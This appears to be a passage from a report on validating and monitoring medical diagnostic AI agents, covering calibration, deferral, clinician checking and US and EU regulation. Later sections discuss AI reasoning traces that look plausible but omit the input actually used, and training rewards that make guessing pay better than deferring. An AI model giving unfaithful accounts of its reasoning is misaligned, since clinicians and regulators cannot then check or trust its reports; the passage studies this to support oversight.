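The choice of cases can change which system looks better. Zhan and colleagues compared TrustMed-RL with HealthGPT-Pro-27B, a larger medical model, on outside test collections. On cases adapted from medical exam questions, HealthGPT was right in 73.0% and TrustMed-RL in 62.2%. TrustMed-RL did better on a collection of doctor–patient consultations, where it was right in 48.7% of cases and HealthGPT in 39.5%. A hospital that looked at only one of these results could choose the wrong system for its patients.

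Local validation takes many patients, so small practices would need to pool their results. If the observed accuracy is 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about nine percentage points either way with 100 patients and about four and a half with 400. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, 1,000 consecutive patients would include only about 20 who have it. If the agent recognized 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

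### Confidence that matches accuracy

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it corresponds to how often the agent is right. Of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To test this, researchers sort the diagnoses into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

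Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of diagnoses in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose an agent gave 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence, of which 70 were right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 were right. The error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. This average hides the more serious problem that the agent overstates its confidence by 20 points in the 90% group, compared with 5 points in the 60% group.

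Besides being calibrated, an agent's confidence has to be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. An agent that is right in 56% of cases and reports 56% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the doctor decide whom to investigate further. In AMIE's conversations, nobody could detect a difference in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses.

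One way to get such a score is to ask a separate model how well each diagnosis fits the case. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried this on 392 published cases. GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had each produced ten possible diagnoses per case in 2023. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then read the case description and calculated the perplexity of each diagnosis, which is lower when the model finds the words more predictable:

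$$\text{PPL}(d \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid c, x_{<i})\right)$$

In this formula, *c* is the case description and *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N</sub>* are the tokens of the diagnosis *d*. A perplexity of 43 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of about 1 in 43.

The median score was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped widely, with an AUC of 0.666. In around nine out of ten lists that included the correct diagnosis, it scored better than the average for the incorrect ones. That is an easy comparison, because a few very improbable diagnoses can raise the average sharply. The correct diagnosis did not reliably score better than the strongest incorrect one, which is the comparison a doctor needs.

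Hirosawa and colleagues point out that perplexity can also depend on the length of a disease's name and how common its words are, so a rare disease might score badly however well it fits the patient. A larger scoring model might do better, but developers would still have to convert its score into a probability before anyone could test its calibration.

A system that is well calibrated in one clinic may not be in another. If a system correctly reported a 69% probability of disease for patients it flagged in the referral hospital, that figure would be far too high in the general practice, where the correct probability is 16%. Developers can correct for this with the odds formula if they know how common the disease is locally and if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

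### Deferral when evidence is missing or corrupted

Sometimes an AI agent should not give a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information. They give the example of an intensive care patient with chest pain and breathlessness who has had no conclusive angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries). This patient may have a heart attack or takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a temporary weakness of the heart muscle that often follows severe stress. The two conditions need different treatment.

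The ConfiDx models learned to recognize when the evidence for a diagnosis was incomplete, but they did this less well on notes from a second hospital. Their accuracy at recognizing uncertainty averaged 49.7% there, compared with 59 to 66% on notes from the hospital used in training. Their explanations of the uncertainty at the second hospital were right in only 16.2% of cases on average. A model without this training would do worse, since the best one reached only 5.7% on the original hospital's notes. But even with ConfiDx, a doctor at the second hospital shouldn't take the absence of a warning to mean that the evidence is complete.

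Evidence can also be present and wrong. Zhan and colleagues tested this by sometimes replacing a scan that the agent had ordered with an unsuitable one, either the wrong type of image (say, an ultrasound instead of a CT scan) or an image of the wrong part of the body. The agent was supposed to notice the mismatch and hand the case to a clinician. The table also shows how often each model diagnosed the cases with intact evidence correctly:

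| Model | Diagnosis correct | Wrong type of image noticed | Wrong body part noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMed-RL after imitation only | 24.7% | 92.2% | 73.3% | 3.9% |
| TrustMed-RL after reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 82.2% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 97.8% | 88.7% | 4.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved the agent's diagnoses but made it less likely to notice when an image showed the wrong body part. After training, it missed nearly half of these swapped images. A hospital that compared only the accuracy of the two versions would not detect this decline. The size of the decline is somewhat uncertain because an agent sees a swapped image only if it orders that scan, so the two versions did not face exactly the same swaps. GPT-5's results suggest that diagnosis can improve without this decline.

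These swaps are also among the easier errors to notice. Neither check would reveal that a scan of the right type and body part came from another patient, as the swapped blood sample did.

False alarms also matter, for the same reason as in the general practice. If one scan in 1,000 shows the wrong body part, TrustMed-RL would flag about half of such scans and raise about 22 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Only about one alarm in 43 would be real, so a busy doctor might soon stop reading the alarms.

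Whether an agent defers in ordinary difficult cases depends partly on its reward. Zhan and colleagues rewarded deferral on cases that several models had repeatedly failed to solve, raising the reward from 0.15 to 0.45 during training. On any other case, an agent was penalized 0.05 for saying the case was beyond its knowledge. A wrong diagnosis after some investigation normally earned zero and a correct one earned up to 1, so even an agent with a 5% chance of being right on these cases would earn more on average by guessing.

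In a clinic, the balance is different. If a deferral costs *c*, a wrong diagnosis costs *e*, and the agent's probability of being right is *p*, it should defer whenever

$$(1-p)\,e > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{e}$$

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a deferral, the agent should defer when *p*, its estimated probability that the diagnosis is correct, is below 90%. This works only if *p* is calibrated, so an overconfident agent will defer too rarely even with the right threshold.

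A test of deferral should report how many cases the agent handed over and how accurate it was on the rest. If an agent that would be right in 700 of 1,000 cases defers on 200 at random, it will still be right in about 70% of the rest. If instead 150 of those 200 are cases it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises to 81%. TrustMed-RL correctly diagnosed 10.2% of the cases classed as unsolvable, but this figure doesn't show how often it deferred on the others.

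### Checks a clinician has time to make

If a trace makes twelve factual claims and each takes 40 seconds to check, a doctor would need eight minutes to check them all, which is most of a short appointment. The most important claims should therefore come first, with links to the relevant line of the record or guideline. The trace may emphasize the wrong claims, but developers could use perturbation tests to find which findings change the diagnosis and put those first.

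To test whether the checks work, researchers can plant a few discrepancies between the claims and the linked sources, then count how many of them clinicians find when working at their normal pace. Giving clinicians unlimited time would make the checks look more effective than they are.

An independent first judgement by the clinician makes her agreement with the agent more informative. Suppose the doctor and the agent are each right in 70% of cases, make their errors independently, and name the same wrong disease in a fifth of the cases in which both are wrong. When they agree, the diagnosis is right with probability

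$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2} \approx 96\%$$

In practice, some patients are hard for both the doctor and the agent to diagnose. If both were wrong in 20% of cases and named the same wrong disease in half of those, a diagnosis they agreed on would have an 86% chance of being right. If the doctor always adopted the agent's diagnosis, their agreement would leave the chance at 70%, the agent's own accuracy.

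To rely on an agent's diagnosis, a clinician has to record her own before she sees it, even though she may then be too reluctant to accept the agent's. A clinic can measure this risk by randomly assigning cases so that doctors see the agent's diagnosis either before or after recording their own, then comparing how often they accept right and wrong diagnoses in each group. In an emergency, there may be no time for a separate assessment, and the other conditions for relying on the agent then have to be stricter to compensate.

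### Monitoring after deployment

Validation shows how an agent performed in the past, but its performance may change afterwards. A hospital may start sending different patients to the agent, a laboratory may change its units, or the developer may replace the underlying model, as happened halfway through the AMIE study. The clinic therefore needs to log each recommendation, the doctor's first judgement, what the doctor did and the final diagnosis.

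The final diagnosis is the hardest part to obtain. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may order no further tests, so the error never enters the log and the agent's accuracy looks better than it is. To avoid this, the clinic can follow up a random sample of patients, including those whose diagnosis everyone agreed on. The clinic would need about 170 confirmed diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%. At ten a week, collecting them would take about four months, which is too long to wait to detect a bad update. The clinic should therefore also test each new version before the update on a fixed set of local cases, some with missing or swapped evidence.

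### What American and European law require

The US Congress took up the idea of checkable reasons in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accordingly divides such software into "non-device" products, which the exemption covers, and "device" products, which it regulates. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four of these criteria:

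1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

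FDA's current interpretation is in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). By these criteria, TrustMed-RL would probably count as a device because it analyses images, and so would AMIE because it gives possible diagnoses to patients. Deep-DxSearch is more likely to be exempt because it reads text and gives a ranked list of diseases. However, FDA expects reference material to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and the Wikipedia articles in the agent's library might not qualify.

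The fourth criterion excludes time-critical decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, citing a single conference paper from 2004. The exclusion applies to the case of the man with chest pain. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting in March, officials gave the example of software that uses an ECG report and laboratory markers of heart damage to identify possible heart attacks. That software is a device even if it explains the basis of its recommendations well.

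Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but an official said at the meeting that not every warning about harm within 24 hours fails it. Use in acute care alone doesn't determine whether software fails, either. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical.

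The FDA may also choose not to regulate software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The recommendation can be a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But exemption isn't evidence that the software is accurate, so a hospital that uses exempt software has even more reason to validate it locally.

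Software with a plausible but unfaithful reasoning trace might still meet the fourth criterion, because none of FDA's recommendations includes a test of faithfulness. An official said at the March meeting that software with a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. To enable that review, FDA recommends stating the intended use and required inputs, describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and showing relevant patient information, including missing or corrupted data. A trace alone would therefore not be enough. FDA may also ask for evidence from usability testing, but it prescribes no particular test, and clinicians who find a trace clear and useful have judged only its plausibility.

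Whether software with an unfaithful trace passes under the FDA guidance depends on what "basis" means. If it means medical grounds that would support the diagnosis, the software might pass, because a doctor can check the trace against the record and the guidelines. But a trace that omits the decisive referral letter fails if "basis" means what the software actually used. The second reading fits the guidance better, since FDA wants developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation and explain how the logic applied to the patient. In practice, an unfaithful trace could still pass, because nobody would discover the omission without a perturbation test.

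The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess. Its developers must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks. They must also design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. As of October 2026, these duties did not yet apply to medical devices. Like the American guidance, the Act sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

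### A case-study report that would count as evidence

Developers could make their case studies far more informative without inventing any new methods. A report would need the following:

1. A sampling rule that the developers fix before they run the agent. They draw the cases at random or take consecutive patients, and publish every case drawn. Thirty is a reasonable minimum, although thirty clean cases would still leave room for an error rate of 10%.
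2. Failures in their natural proportion. If the agent fails rarely, the developers add a separate random sample of failures and label it as such. Deferrals count as outcomes and stay in the report.
3. Full logs, with every query, result and reasoning passage, the versions of the model and the library, and no unmarked cuts.
4. Reruns of each case, some unchanged and some perturbed. The perturbations include reversing a decisive finding, removing other doctors' suspicions from the notes and replacing the retrieved records. The report gives the share of runs in which the diagnosis changed and in which the trace mentioned the cause.
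5. Clinicians' decisions on the wrong answers. Clinicians record their own diagnosis first, then see the agent's answer with or without the trace, as chance decides. The report states how many wrong diagnoses each group accepted, along with how many right ones it rejected.

The computing would cost little. Sixty cases with twenty runs each make 1,200 runs, whereas Zhan and colleagues ran 36,864 simulated consultations (256 × 144) in a single round of reinforcement learning. Clinicians' time would be the main expense, especially for the last item, and developers who can't afford it could still publish the other four.
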